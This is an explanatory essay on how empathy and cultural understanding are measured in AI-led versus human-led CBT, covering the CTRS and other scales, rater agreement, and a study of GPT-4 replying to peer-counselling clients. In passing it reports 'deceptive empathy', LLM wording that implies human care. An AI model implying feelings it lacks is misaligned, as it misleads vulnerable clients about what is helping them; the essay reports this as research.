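# Empathy and cultural understanding in AI-led and human-led cognitive behavioural therapy: the gaps and how they are measured

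## What a CBT session requires, and what empathy and cultural responsiveness mean in it

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking therapy that helps a client notice, test and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviours. Aaron Beck developed it in the 1960s, and therapists now use it for depression, anxiety, eating disorders, insomnia and many other problems. When people want a large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, to act as a therapist, they most often tell it to follow CBT. Researchers disagree about whether an LLM does this with as much empathy and understanding of a client's culture as a human counsellor, partly because "empathy", "session" and "human counsellor" mean different things in different studies.

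### The cognitive model

CBT starts from the claim that a person's feelings and behaviour follow from how they interpret an event, which they usually do at once and without deliberation. StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives the example of a friend who passes you in a hallway without saying hello. If you think "he hates me", you feel upset and avoid him next time, but if you think "he is in a hurry", you feel nothing much and carry on as before.

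These instant interpretations are automatic thoughts. They rest on rules for living, such as "to be accepted, I should always please others", which in turn rest on core beliefs, such as "I am unlovable". Therapists also work with a list of cognitive distortions, which are common errors in reasoning. Catastrophizing means fixing on the worst possible outcome, and mind reading means assuming you know what others think. "Should" statements are rigid rules that a person applies whatever the circumstances. This last category is awkward because many ordinary moral duties are also expressed with "should".

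### One client, one session

Ruth, an invented client, works at the front desk of a dental practice. On Tuesday she booked two patients into the same slot, and her manager asked her to stay behind to talk. Since then she has slept badly and eaten lunch alone in her car.

Ruth's session opens with a check on her mood, a look back at last week and a review of her homework. She and the therapist then set an agenda. Ruth wants to talk about Tuesday and about her sister's wedding, and they agree to start with Tuesday. The *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (Young and Beck, 1980) is the guide to the CTRS, the standard observer scale of CBT competence. It allows about five minutes for setting the agenda and no more than one or two problems on it.

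Next the therapist looks for the troubling thought by asking what went through Ruth's mind when the manager spoke to her. Ruth answers, "She's finally noticed I can't do this job." The therapist may well have guessed this, but Young and Beck tell therapists not to suggest a thought that the patient has not mentioned. They call this "clairvoyance", and object that it leaves the patient unable to find such thoughts alone at home, and that a wrong guess misdirects the session.

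The next step is guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions that lead clients to their own conclusions. Telling Ruth that one double booking proves nothing would be poor CBT, even though it is probably true. The therapist asks what her manager actually said (that the software should have blocked the booking, and how to catch it next time), how many bookings she makes in a week (about two hundred), and what she would think of a colleague with the same record. After a pause, Ruth says she would think the colleague was fine.

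Young and Beck compare a good therapist to a skilled teacher and a bad one to a lawyer or "high pressure salesman", and they list acting like a salesman among trainees' most common faults. In their example of this fault, a depressed student says "I think I'm just stupid", the therapist replies that the student did very well until a year ago, and the student answers that the work was easier then. In the scale's newer wording, Miller (2022, *CTRS-R and CBT Checklist*) similarly asks whether the therapist helped the client reach a cognitive shift while avoiding directions, arguments and coercion.

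Counting question marks will not identify guided discovery, however, because the 1980 manual also lets a therapist explain, confront, self-disclose and even forcefully repeat a point that therapist and patient have already established. Identifying it requires judging, from a whole stretch of conversation, whether the therapist seems overall to be collaborating with the patient or arguing.

Ruth then puts an alternative thought into her own words: "I made a mistake the system should have caught, and she was showing me how to avoid it." The therapist did not know in advance that she would reach this thought. Young and Beck insist that the therapist stay neutral, because the patient's belief will sometimes be correct. If the manager had issued a formal warning, the session would have turned to what Ruth could do about it.

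For homework, Ruth will write down how she expects her colleagues to behave if she joins them for lunch on Thursday, then go and record what happens. The therapist asks what might stop her from doing this. At the end of the session, Ruth sums up the main points herself, because depressed patients often say they understand just to comply. The therapist then asks whether anything in the session bothered her.

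### Why CBT is collaborative

Ruth had a say in nearly every step, including the topic, the evidence, the wording of the new thought and the homework. CBT therapists call the method collaborative because patients take part in this way. Young and Beck write that collaboration keeps therapist and patient working toward the same goals, gives the patient less cause to resist, and reveals misunderstandings sooner. They add that rapport requires the therapist to fit the structure and style of the therapy to the patient, as well as to show warmth and empathy.

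The wider term is the therapeutic alliance, which means the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. The definition comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin, and *Practitioners’ experience of the working alliance in a blended cognitive–behavioural therapy intervention* defines each part. Goals are what the patient wants from therapy, tasks are the agreed activities that should lead there, and the bond is a partnership of liking, trust and respect. Ruth's goal might be to stop dreading work, and her task is the lunch on Thursday. The bond made it possible for her to tell a near stranger about eating in the car.

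Flückiger (2018) drew on more than 300 studies and found that clients with a stronger alliance tend to have better outcomes. This held across types of therapy, across countries, and in both face-to-face and internet-based treatment. The finding is a correlation, and clients who are already improving may think better of their therapist. It is less clear whether a client can have an alliance with software. Bordin described the alliance as being between a person seeking change and a "change agent", and *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* suggests that this term could include apps.

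### Four things that go by the name of empathy

Suppose Ruth laughs as she tells her story and calls it "a bit embarrassing". The therapist may infer that she is in fact ashamed, may also feel some of that shame, and may say, "It sounds as though that really stung." Ruth may or may not feel understood.

Psychologists call the inference cognitive empathy and the shared feeling affective empathy. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* treats them as separable abilities that depend on partly different brain networks, so one can be impaired while the other is intact. The therapist's remark is expressed empathy, the understanding and concern an observer can see in the therapist's words. Ruth's sense of being understood is perceived empathy, which the older psychotherapy literature calls received empathy.

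Studies of LLMs define affective empathy in different ways. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it as emotionally sharing another's feelings, and reports that the language models it tested scored well below human participants on it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as the capacity to generate a response suited to the other person's state. Under that definition, a well-worded reply counts as affective empathy whether or not the model feels anything. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model's affective empathy, each correct under its own definition.

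A rater with a transcript can judge only one of the four kinds, expressed empathy. Only the client, or a reader standing in for the client, can report perceived empathy. The other two can be measured to some extent. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) describes studies in which therapists rated their own empathy, and tests of "empathic accuracy" in which therapists predicted how clients would describe themselves. But neither kind can be judged from a transcript, and a chatbot's report of its own feelings is just more generated text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's wording can strike a reader as caring even though the model is only predicting text. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) calls such wording "deceptive empathy" when it implies human care.

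How much does the hidden part matter to the client? Elliott and colleagues pooled 59 samples with 3,599 clients and found a correlation of .31 between therapist empathy and outcome, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in how clients fared. The link held about equally across schools of therapy. It varied with who did the measuring:

| Measure of empathy | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|
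| Client's rating | .32 |
| Outside observer's rating | .25 |
| Therapist's self-rating | .20 |
| Empathic accuracy | .08 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The gap between clients and observers was not statistically significant, and the accuracy figure comes from only five results. Still, *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018), the same team's updated analysis with 82 samples, reported an overall correlation of .28, and accuracy measures were again the weakest predictors of outcome. The client's perception of empathy seems to matter more than the accuracy of the therapist's inferences, which may favour AI-led therapy. But these correlations come from therapy with human therapists, so they cannot show whether feeling understood by software brings the same benefit.

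Earlier studies reviewed by Elliott and colleagues found that different measures of empathy generally agree only weakly with one another, and that observers' ratings of taped sessions correlate only moderately with clients' own ratings. Observers can therefore rate a counsellor as empathic when the client does not.

### Culture in the session

Cultural responsiveness means noticing how a client's culture, religion and values affect the problem, and adjusting the therapy to them. CBT needs this because its methods can favour some cultural values over others, even though its vocabulary sounds neutral. Hays (2019), in *Culturally Responsive Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, argues that therapy in the United States tends to value assertiveness over subtlety, change over acceptance, and personal independence over interdependence. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinician-Reported Person-Centered Culturally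 Responsive Practices for Youth with OCD and Anxiety* said that core CBT techniques may rest on assumptions about individualism and about how people should express emotion.

Hays describes a Vietnamese man in his early twenties who lives in the United States with his parents and younger siblings and is anxious about conflicts at home and at work. Suppose he says, "I should not move out while my family needs me." The thought is reasonable within his family's culture, and it expresses a duty to others and a respect for elders that he may fully endorse. A therapist using the standard list of cognitive distortions might still see it as a "should" statement and encourage him to question his parents' authority and find his own place. Hays expects that this challenge would damage the therapist's credibility and probably drive the client out of therapy, unless he and his family are open to other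 views. She suggests teaching him to solve problems, handle conflict and tolerate frustration, without challenging the core belief.

A thought can also be reasonable because it describes a real danger. Psychiatric Times' *Validation of Minoritized Experiences* (2023) describes a hypothetical Black client who says they are afraid to go near police officers because of police killings of people who look like them. A therapist looking for distortions might ask whether the police have ever threatened the client personally. The article calls that reply invalidating and suggests "Of course you are scared" instead.

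Therapists can adjust CBT to a client's culture in two ways, a distinction that Naz, Gregory and Bahu (2019), in *Addressing issues of race, ethnicity and culture in CBT*, take from a 2016 handbook by Andrew Beck. One is culturally adapted CBT, in which clinicians rewrite the treatment beforehand for one ethnic group and one disorder. They keep its active components and change the language, examples and metaphors. For instance, a programme for Muslim clients with depression encourages them to take an active part through the story of the Prophet telling a Bedouin to tie up his camel first and then trust in Allah. Translation alone does not achieve this. Naz and colleagues recall a British service that carefully translated a computerised CBT course into Tamil and showed it at a temple. Community leaders objected at once because the course used a trip to the pub as its example of getting out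 and about.

In culturally sensitive CBT, the therapist follows the ordinary method and adjusts it case by case. One of the same three authors, a white therapist, was seeing a Black British mother who feared for her teenage son because of how he behaved when angry. When she said, "He's going to be a big man," the therapist answered, "A big, black man", and she could then talk about how strangers might see him.

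Cultural responsiveness requires more than knowing facts about a group. Hays compares two middle-aged, urban American Indian women, one raised in her Native culture and the other adopted into a European American family. The first might welcome the suggestion of a traditional healing practice, while the second might feel that it rests on a racist assumption.

### From scripted chatbots to LLM counsellors

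Woebot and Wysa, two well-known CBT chatbots that predate the current systems, worked from predefined scripts. Hodson and Williamson (2024) note in *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?* that Wysa used AI to select among replies that therapists had written. A clinician could in principle check all of these replies before any client saw them, but scripts could not provide good answers to messages that their designers had not foreseen.

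An LLM composes each reply afresh by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. To turn one into a counsellor, somebody writes instructions in ordinary language, called a system prompt, which the software places before the conversation without changing the model itself. The peer counsellors whom Iftikhar and colleagues observed wrote such a prompt from their own CBT training manual. It instructed the model to explain how thoughts influence feelings and behaviour, and to guide users in identifying and challenging unhelpful thoughts. When the counsellors found a gap, they added a line such as "Ask the user about their values after they share their troubling thought." An instruction like that can get the model to ask the question, but how it uses the answer depends on the model. Good results for Woebot are therefore weak evidence about an LLM counsellor, and vice versa.

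### What studies compare, and with whom

Studies compare humans and machines over three lengths of interaction. The shortest is a single reply to one client message. Some tests are even narrower. In June 2023, Hodson and Williamson gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard isolated exercises from the "catch it, check it, change it" routine, a plain-language version of what Ruth did with her thought. Therapists judged that Bard had improved 19 of 20 unhelpful thoughts and ChatGPT-4 had improved 16, though one therapist remarked that several rewrites missed the underlying bias. The chatbots did not have to draw the thought out of a reluctant client first or respond to a client who disagreed.

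Unlike a single reply, a session lets the therapist and client respond to each other. *Proxy patients’ perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* describes empathy as a repeated cycle in which one person senses a feeling and expresses that understanding, and the other receives it. A single reply ends before the client has reacted, so the cycle is incomplete. Pacing and guided discovery can also be observed only over a session.

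The longest unit is a course of treatment, typically an hour a week for 8 to 12 weeks according to StatPearls. Raters can see whether the counsellor follows up on homework or recovers from a mistake only if they look across the course. Elliott and colleagues describe a therapist who for several sessions passed over a client's hints that his childhood mattered. The therapy moved forward after she eventually took them up. A rater who saw only the first session could fairly have given her a low score, but would not have seen her correct the mistake.

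The human side of the comparison varies just as much. A peer counsellor is a layperson trained to give support, without a clinical licence. On the platform that Iftikhar and colleagues studied, this training took 25 to 40 hours. A trainee is studying for the profession and sees clients under supervision. A licensed therapist has finished that training and answers to a licensing body. An LLM that matches a peer counsellor may still fall well short of a licensed therapist. Iftikhar and colleagues avoid calling what an LLM counsellor provides "therapy" because they define therapy as a licensed clinical practice, which also excludes peer counselling.

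## The scales used to rate therapists, and how far raters agree

Researchers comparing peer counsellors, licensed therapists and LLMs need to rate them all on the same scale. For CBT they usually use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote to judge human therapists. According to James, Blackburn and Reichelt (2001), in *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)*, the 1980 version had 13 items and the 1988 version had 11, but the 11-item form in use today is still dated 1980. Affrunti and Creed (2019), reprinted in the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), cite a review that found more than 60 measures of how well therapists deliver CBT, of which the CTRS was the most widely used. Clinical trials use it to check that therapists delivered CBT, and training programmes use it to decide who is competent.

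### Eleven items and a threshold

Young and Beck's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (1980) has 11 items. A rater reviews a whole session and scores the therapist from 0 to 6 on each item, so totals run from 0 to 66. The scale describes the behaviour that earns a 0, 2, 4 or 6, and the rater picks an odd number when the therapist falls between two descriptions. Six items make up a subscale for general therapeutic skills, and the other five cover conceptualization, strategy and technique.

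The usual threshold for competence is a total of 40, a convention from clinical trials. That averages a little over 3.6 per item, between "satisfactory" and "good" on the form's scale. Only the total counts, so a therapist can pass with a very low score on any one item.

Three items relate to empathy, and Understanding is the closest to expressed empathy. Therapists get a 2 if they can rephrase what the client explicitly said but repeatedly miss what the client conveyed more subtly. They get a 4 if they generally grasp both, and a 6 if they are also adept at conveying that understanding through words and tone. Young and Beck add in the manual that a therapist at this level may be able to predict how and why the client reacts in particular situations, so the item also covers some cognitive empathy, as far as a rater can infer it.

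Interpersonal Effectiveness is a single score for warmth, concern, confidence, genuineness and professionalism, so the rater has to decide how to score a therapist who is thoroughly professional but rather cold. Collaboration covers rapport and whether therapist and client work as a team on a problem both consider important.

Suppose Ruth, the dental receptionist, sees a different therapist. They agree on an agenda in three minutes, go over her homework, and spend most of the hour on her thought that she can't do her job. When Ruth laughs and calls the episode "a bit embarrassing", the therapist answers "So you were a bit embarrassed" and returns to the worksheet. She starts to explain why she eats lunch in her car, and the therapist cuts in, a little impatiently, to keep to time. The therapist asks good questions about evidence at first, but then starts trying to persuade her. Ruth leaves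 with a clear, well-chosen task for Thursday.

The table sets plausible scores for this session beside those of another invented therapist, who listens closely and lets the hour wander.

| Item | What earns a 6 | Tidy therapist | Warm therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Sets target problems with the client, ranks them, follows the plan | 6 | 2 |
| Feedback | Keeps checking the client's understanding and reactions | 4 | 4 |
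| Understanding | Grasps the client's "internal reality" and conveys this | 2 | 6 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | Shows warmth, concern, confidence, genuineness and professionalism suited to this client | 2 | 6 |
| Collaboration | Encourages the client to take an active part, e.g. by offering choices | 2 | 5 |
| Pacing | Tactfully limits side topics, moves at the client's speed | 5 | 2 |
| Guided Discovery | Helps clients draw their own conclusions | 3 | 4 |
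| Key Cognitions or Behaviours | Focuses on the thoughts or behaviours most relevant to the problem | 5 | 3 |
| Strategy for Change | Follows a consistent, promising plan | 5 | 2 |
| Application of Techniques | Uses CBT techniques skilfully and resourcefully | 5 | 2 |
| Homework | Reviews the last task and tailors the next | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **44** | **36** |

The tidy therapist passes with only 6 of the 18 points available on the three empathy-related items, while the warm therapist gets 17 of them and fails. In principle, a therapist could score 0 on all three items and still reach 48, though one who was hostile and kept missing the patient's point would be unlikely to do well on the rest. The general skills subscale shows little of this difference in empathy because it also includes Agenda, Feedback and Pacing. The tidy therapist gets 21 of 36 on that subscale and the warm one 25,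 so the gap shrinks from 11 points to four.

### What real scores look like

Scores from real sessions support treating these three items as a separate group. Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Structure of Competence*, analysed 1,264 sessions by 413 therapists in a University of Pennsylvania programme that trains community clinicians in CBT. From one session to another, scores for Understanding, Interpersonal Effectiveness and Collaboration tended to rise and fall together, separately from the items on structure and those on technique. Across therapists, though, those who scored higher on one item tended to score higher on all of them.

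Some of that may come from the raters. Young and Beck say the most serious problem they observed was the "halo effect", in which a rater who thinks a therapist is good rates that therapist high on everything. This would make the profiles of my two invented therapists harder to tell apart.

Affrunti and Creed studied 1,298 sessions from the same programme. Interpersonal Effectiveness correlated least with the total score (.52), and Application of Techniques correlated most (.85). The therapists averaged 3.83 on Interpersonal Effectiveness, their highest-scoring item, and 1.83 on Homework, their lowest. So they lost most of their marks on structure and technique, which are also the easiest to specify in a system prompt. An LLM counsellor that reliably sets an agenda and assigns homework could get a higher total score than these therapists without matching their rapport.

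It also matters which therapists an LLM is up against. Goldberg and colleagues report an average total of 19.9 before training and 38.8 at the follow-up six months after it. An LLM scoring 30 would look better than human therapists in the first comparison and worse in the second. And one session is a thin sample of anybody's work: only 12% of the variation in totals lay between therapists, and the other 88% lay between sessions by the same therapist. (Part of that 88% is improvement, since the recordings span the training.)

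Affrunti and Creed call the evidence mixed on whether clients improve more when their therapists score higher on the scale. They cite one study that linked total scores to clients' own ratings of their depression, and another that linked total scores to clinicians' ratings of depression but not to clients' ratings.

### Culture has no item

None of the 11 items on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale scores cultural responsiveness, and the manual has no guidance on culture, ethnicity or religion. The Beck Institute's newer version, set out in *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022), has no such item either.

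A rater can still penalise a cultural failure indirectly. Young and Beck warn against therapists who project their own attitudes, or conventional ones, onto the patient. A therapist who did this to the Vietnamese client Hays describes would deserve a low score for Understanding. But the rater has to notice the projection. A rater who shares the therapist's assumptions may mistake "I should not move out while my family needs me" for a clear cognitive distortion and reward the therapist for identifying it.

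The manual includes an exercise for such thoughts, in which the therapist and patient identify a "should" and devise an experiment to see what happens if the patient disobeys it. Young and Beck intend this for rules that are absolute, unrealistic or excessive, but telling these from a duty the client endorses takes cultural knowledge, which the scale does not require raters to have. If a client endorses the duty, a well-run experiment could score well on Strategy, Application and Homework and still cause him to leave therapy.

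Two counsellors with equal CTRS totals may therefore differ greatly in cultural responsiveness. Detecting the difference requires another scale or written comments from the raters. Iftikhar and colleagues collected such comments and based their findings about culture on these and on the peer counsellors' observations.

### From recordings to typed conversations

Young and Beck wrote for raters who could usually see or hear the therapist. Their form lists transcripts as an acceptable source, alongside videotape, audiotape and live observation, but a typed session, unlike a spoken one that is later transcribed, never involved a tone of voice. The descriptions of a 6 for Feedback and for Understanding both mention non-verbal behaviour, and according to the manual, warmth should show in tone and eye contact. Raters of typed sessions must either waive these requirements or score every counsellor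 below full marks, and two teams that choose differently will give the same text different scores.

The problem is worse in Miller's version, which scores each item from 0 to 3. A 3 for Understanding requires a combination of words, expressions, gestures, tone and body language. Read literally, this limits any text counsellor, human or machine, to a 2. A 2 for Pacing requires a session of 40 to 60 minutes, but an LLM has no natural session length, and the typed peer-counselling sessions that Iftikhar and colleagues studied averaged an hour and 40 minutes.

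### How the ICC measures agreement

A score reflects the rater as well as the session. To find out how much, researchers have several raters score the same sessions and compute an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), for which 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The calculation splits the variation in scores into three parts: S for differences between sessions, R for differences in how generous the raters are overall, and E for the disagreement left over. Two versions are common:

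ICC for consistency = S / (S + E)

ICC for absolute agreement = S / (S + R + E)

Say rater A gives four sessions 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both put the sessions in the same order with the same gaps, so E is 0. The variance of either rater's scores is 1.67, which is S. The raters' averages are 3.5 and 1.5, and the variance of those two numbers is 2, which is R. The ICC for consistency is then 1.67 / 1.67 = 1, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 1.67 / (1.67 + 2), or about 0.45. (With real data E is rarely 0, and the estimates of S and R need a correction for it.)

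Which version to use depends on the design. If A and B both score every human and AI session, B's severity affects both sides equally, so consistency is enough. If A scores the humans and B scores the AI, a difference in severity could account for the whole result. Severity also matters whenever a study reports who reached 40, because a two-point gap between raters on each of 11 items adds up to 22 points.

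The mean of A's and B's scores has a higher absolute agreement, about 0.63, because averaging two raters halves R. A reader therefore needs to know whether an ICC describes one rater or the average of several.

The ICC also falls when the sessions are very alike, because S is then small and even minor disagreements between raters have a large effect. This could easily happen with LLM counsellors, if one model with one prompt produces similar sessions every time. A low ICC in such a study might mean that the raters were careless, that the scale does not suit the material, or only that the sessions differed little.

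### How far trained raters agree

Reported reliability for the CTRS ranges from moderate to high. Goldberg and colleagues cite an ICC of .59 from the original 1986 evaluation and .84 from a 2016 study. Affrunti and Creed found an ICC of .89 for total scores on 45 sessions, using a version that counts it as disagreement when one rater scores more harshly than another.

Affrunti and Creed's raters were doctoral-level CBT experts. Before starting, each had to score five sessions in a row within one point of a reference score on every item, and the group then met regularly to keep their scoring consistent. Affrunti and Creed note that some studies with lower agreement between raters used undergraduates or others without CBT expertise.

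Even experts in this training programme did not always agree so well. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, the programme's consultants reached an ICC of only .61 on 15 sessions, but they agreed on whether the therapist had reached 40 in 93% of them. Raters can differ by several points on a session and still agree on this if their scores are far from 40.

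German raters agreed somewhat less when using a 14-item version. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* reports ICCs between .51 and .74 at different points in treatment. The notation used usually means that these ICCs give the reliability of two raters' average score, which would put the reliability of a single rater's score at roughly .34 to .59.

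Agreement also varies by item. Young and Beck wrote in their manual that raters found Understanding one of the hardest items to agree on, and that agreement on Interpersonal Effectiveness had been "less than ideal". In Affrunti and Creed's data, Interpersonal Effectiveness, which covers warmth, still had the lowest ICC (.75), followed by Understanding and Guided Discovery (both .77), while Homework had the highest (.94). The three psychologists in Iftikhar and colleagues' study also disagreed about Interpersonal Effectiveness. Thorough training can evidently raise agreement on the empathy items to a respectable level, but without it those items are likely to produce a study's weakest data.

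*TherapyGym* (2026) uses the earlier figure of .59 as a benchmark for its automatic judge, whose ratings have an average correlation of .56 with those of human raters. The two figures are not equivalent, because the .56 is a rank correlation, which ignores whether one rater scores more harshly than another.

### Revised and shortened versions

The CTS-R, a British revision, is one of several scales with confusingly similar names. It comes from Blackburn, James and colleagues (2001), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale*, and has 12 items that raters score from 0 to 6. A 0 means that the therapist did not do that part of the therapy and a 6 means that they did it with very high skill, so each score combines adherence with competence. *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics* gives the national pass mark as 50%, with at least 2 on every item. A therapist with no rapport at all would fall below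 that minimum, but the tidy therapist, whose lowest scores were 2, would meet it.

A therapist needs 22 of 33 points to pass on Miller's scale. A score of 30 is excellent there, but is below the pass mark on the original CTRS and the CTS-R.

A version for psychosis instead uses 60 yes-or-no items. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) had two supervisors rate the same ten sessions on it. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was .71. Raters can mark a step as "appropriately omitted", so that the therapist isn't marked down for leaving it out. That seems sensible for clients whom the standard routine does not suit, though yes-or-no items give little information about how skilfully the therapist did something.

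Developers of LLM counsellors often shorten the CTRS. *DMT-CBT* (2026) keeps six items: Understanding, Interpersonal Effectiveness, Collaboration, Guided Discovery, Focus and Strategy. *PSY-STEP* (2026) uses the same six and adds one for covering automatic thoughts. Six items give at most 36 points, so the threshold of 40 no longer applies. This selection gives empathy more weight, which is useful only if the rater can tell sessions apart. In *Psy-Chronicle* (2026), GPT-4o scored 100 sessions on all 11 items. Six general items that earlier work had used on their own averaged 5.6 out of 6, too close to the maximum to separate the sessions much, while Agenda, Feedback and Homework averaged between 3.5 and 4.

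### Scales for empathy, alliance and culture

Other instruments directly measure empathy and the working alliance, which the CTRS covers in only a few items. Observers use the Therapist Empathy Scale to rate a session, while the much older Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory records how the client experienced the therapist. The Working Alliance Inventory follows Bordin's division of the alliance into goals, tasks and bond. EPITOME is a scheme for coding empathy in written messages.

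Scales for cultural understanding differ in what they count as good practice. The revised Cross-Cultural Counseling Inventory measures cultural competence, meaning a counsellor's awareness, knowledge and skill. The Cultural Humility Scale measures the counsellor's openness to the client's own account of their background. Clients choose the part of their background that matters most to them and rate the counsellor in relation to it. This fits Hays's point that two women from the same group may want opposite things.

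| Scale | Who fills it in | What it covers | Validation with human helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTS-R (2001) | Trained observer | 12 items on CBT competence | High internal consistency; agreement between raters varies |
| Therapist Empathy Scale (2014) | Trained observer | 9 items, including warmth, attunement and acceptance | ICC of .87 to .91 in a study of 315 motivational interviewing sessions |
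| Barrett-Lennard inventory (1962) | Client; also a therapist form | Empathic understanding, regard, unconditionality, congruence | Good internal consistency; long use in outcome research |
| Working Alliance Inventory (1989) | Client, therapist or observer | 36 items, or 12 in the short form | Good internal consistency; scores correlate with outcome |
| EPITOME (2020) | Trained coders or a classifier | Emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations, each 0 to 2 | About 10,000 exchanges from online peer support |
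| Cross-Cultural Counseling Inventory, revised (1991) | Supervisor or other observer | 20 items on skill, awareness and sensitivity | High internal consistency |
| Cultural Humility Scale (2013) | Client | 12 items on respect, openness and unwarranted assumptions | Higher scores go with a stronger alliance |

Researchers have applied the CTRS, the Working Alliance Inventory and EPITOME to AI-led conversations. Pillai and colleagues list six studies that adapt the CTRS to score CBT or benchmark models, most of them with an LLM as the therapist. Clients in chatbot trials have filled in the Working Alliance Inventory, and researchers have used EPITOME mainly to rate single replies, as its designers intended. The Therapist Empathy Scale and the two cultural scales have been used little, if at all, with LLM counsellors. Researchers originally validated every scale in the table on human helpers,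 so a score of 5 may not mean the same thing for an AI.

Some studies have a language model, rather than a client, complete scales meant for clients. *DMT-CBT* uses GPT-4o-mini to score the alliance inventory, and *PSY-STEP* uses GPT-4o to score a questionnaire on how helpful or hindering clients find a session. Because another model is rating the conversation, these scores are closer to an observer's rating than to empathy as clients perceive it, which predicted outcome slightly better in Elliott and colleagues' data.

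Real clients face a different difficulty when they rate a chatbot, because several of these questionnaires are worded as if the therapist has feelings. On the Barrett-Lennard inventory, congruence means that what therapists say matches what they feel, and regard means that they like or value the client. The bond items of the alliance inventory cover whether the therapist likes, respects and cares about the client. Two people who find the same chatbot equally helpful can therefore give it different bond scores, if one answers as if it were a person and agrees that it cares, while the other disagrees because software cannot care about anyone. The higher score may partly reflect what Iftikhar and colleagues call deceptive empathy.

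Items about goals and tasks are less problematic, because a client can judge whether a chatbot worked on the right problem without assuming it has feelings. Observers have the same difficulty as clients when they score Interpersonal Effectiveness. Young and Beck say a therapist should be genuine and should not seem to be playing the role of a therapist, but an LLM counsellor has been instructed to play that role.

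## The same client messages answered by peer counsellors and by GPT-4

Ideally, two counsellors being compared would see the same client. Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University approximated this by reusing transcripts of 27 typed CBT sessions between peer counsellors and real clients. They kept the clients' messages and had GPT-4 write new replies. Licensed psychologists then read both versions of each session.

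GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is now several generations old, so the results describe an early LLM counsellor. They also depend heavily on who does the rating, since two psychologists who read the same sessions reached opposite verdicts. The team has released three versions of the work. In the first preprint, from September 2024, GPT-4 had a small overall lead. In the second, from June 2025, the peer counsellors led on understanding and collaboration. The published paper, from October 2026, gives no scores.

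### Writing the prompt

The sessions in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) came from Cheeseburger Therapy, an online platform where people type with a peer counsellor. From May 2023 to October 2024, one of the researchers observed seven of its counsellors as they tried to get LLMs to run a whole session. The counsellors wrote system prompts and tested them by playing the client, using problems from their own lives. They held 110 of these self-counselling sessions and met in 60 focus groups to discuss what had gone wrong and what to change. They tried three OpenAI models (GPT-4 and its predecessors GPT-3.5 and GPT-3), two versions of Meta's Llama (3.1 and 3.2) and two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models (Haiku and Sonnet). The researchers observed without advising on the prompts.

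The peer counsellors who acted as clients knew enough CBT to notice when a reply went wrong and to steer the model back, which an anxious client without that knowledge may be unable to do. They were also looking for faults. The 110 sessions are therefore good evidence of the kinds of mistake these models made, but not of how often an ordinary client would encounter them.

For the 27 pairs, the researchers used a prompt called HELPERT, which instructed GPT-4 to lead the client through a fixed series of phases. The team that had managed the human sessions wrote the prompt from the peer counsellors' training manual, which combines CBT with Nonviolent Communication, a method for talking about feelings and needs without blame. A licensed therapist also assessed the prompt. Because GPT-4 and the counsellors were supposed to follow the same manual, a difference between them is unlikely to come from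 it.

### Building the pairs

Replacing a counsellor's messages with GPT-4's is difficult because each client message responds to what the original counsellor wrote. Suppose Ruth's human counsellor asks who she eats lunch with, and she types, "Nobody, I eat in my car." Her answer would make no sense if GPT-4 had instead asked her to rate her anxiety out of ten.

The researchers lightly edited the clients' messages to keep the conversation coherent. When GPT-4 misread a client, they corrected the misreading so that the session could continue. But if a client had revealed something only because the human counsellor probed for it, as with Ruth's car, they withheld it unless GPT-4 probed too.

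For the first preprint, two psychologists who specialise in CBT read all 54 sessions, scored each on the CTRS and wrote comments on it. They then said which counsellor in each pair had understood the client and applied the method better. The later versions used three psychologists.

### The client with the panic attack

One client came to the platform after an unexpected panic attack. The peer counsellor asked whether he had been very worried beforehand, and he said he had felt a normal amount of worry. She then asked whether the child he had mentioned in passing was a recent addition to the family, and he said his daughter was seven months old. The counsellor congratulated him, told him that she and her husband were expecting their first baby, and added that even a very welcome child brings a new sense of responsibility.

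He then told her that in his culture, a mother and her newborn spend 40 days at the maternal grandmother's home. He had defied the custom and stayed with them, and now his own mother felt that he had been "taken advantage of". He was also afraid that his state of mind would affect his ability to be there for his daughter. The counsellor restated this in her own words and acknowledged how difficult it can be to defy one's culture.

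The session notes record his troubling thought as "What I'm doing is not enough", along with a fear of losing confidence in his ability to be there for his daughter. They classify the thought as fortune telling, the distortion of treating a feared future as certain. His new thought is that he will care for himself out of love, so that he can enjoy his family, and will accept that fear may come naturally.

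GPT-4 did not ask whether he had a history of panic attacks. It saw the message mentioning his child but did not ask whether the child had arrived recently. Because it never asked, the researchers never gave it the messages about the 40 days or his mother, and the session did not address what was worrying him.

The first part of this failure is solid evidence, because the child had already come up and nothing in the design forced GPT-4 to let the subject pass. The rest of the session follows from that omission and the rule about withheld information. A live client might have brought up the 40 days anyway, perhaps at the next open question, and GPT-4 could then have handled the custom well or badly. The case shows that GPT-4 missed a chance to uncover a cultural problem, but not how it would have responded to a client who stated the problem outright.

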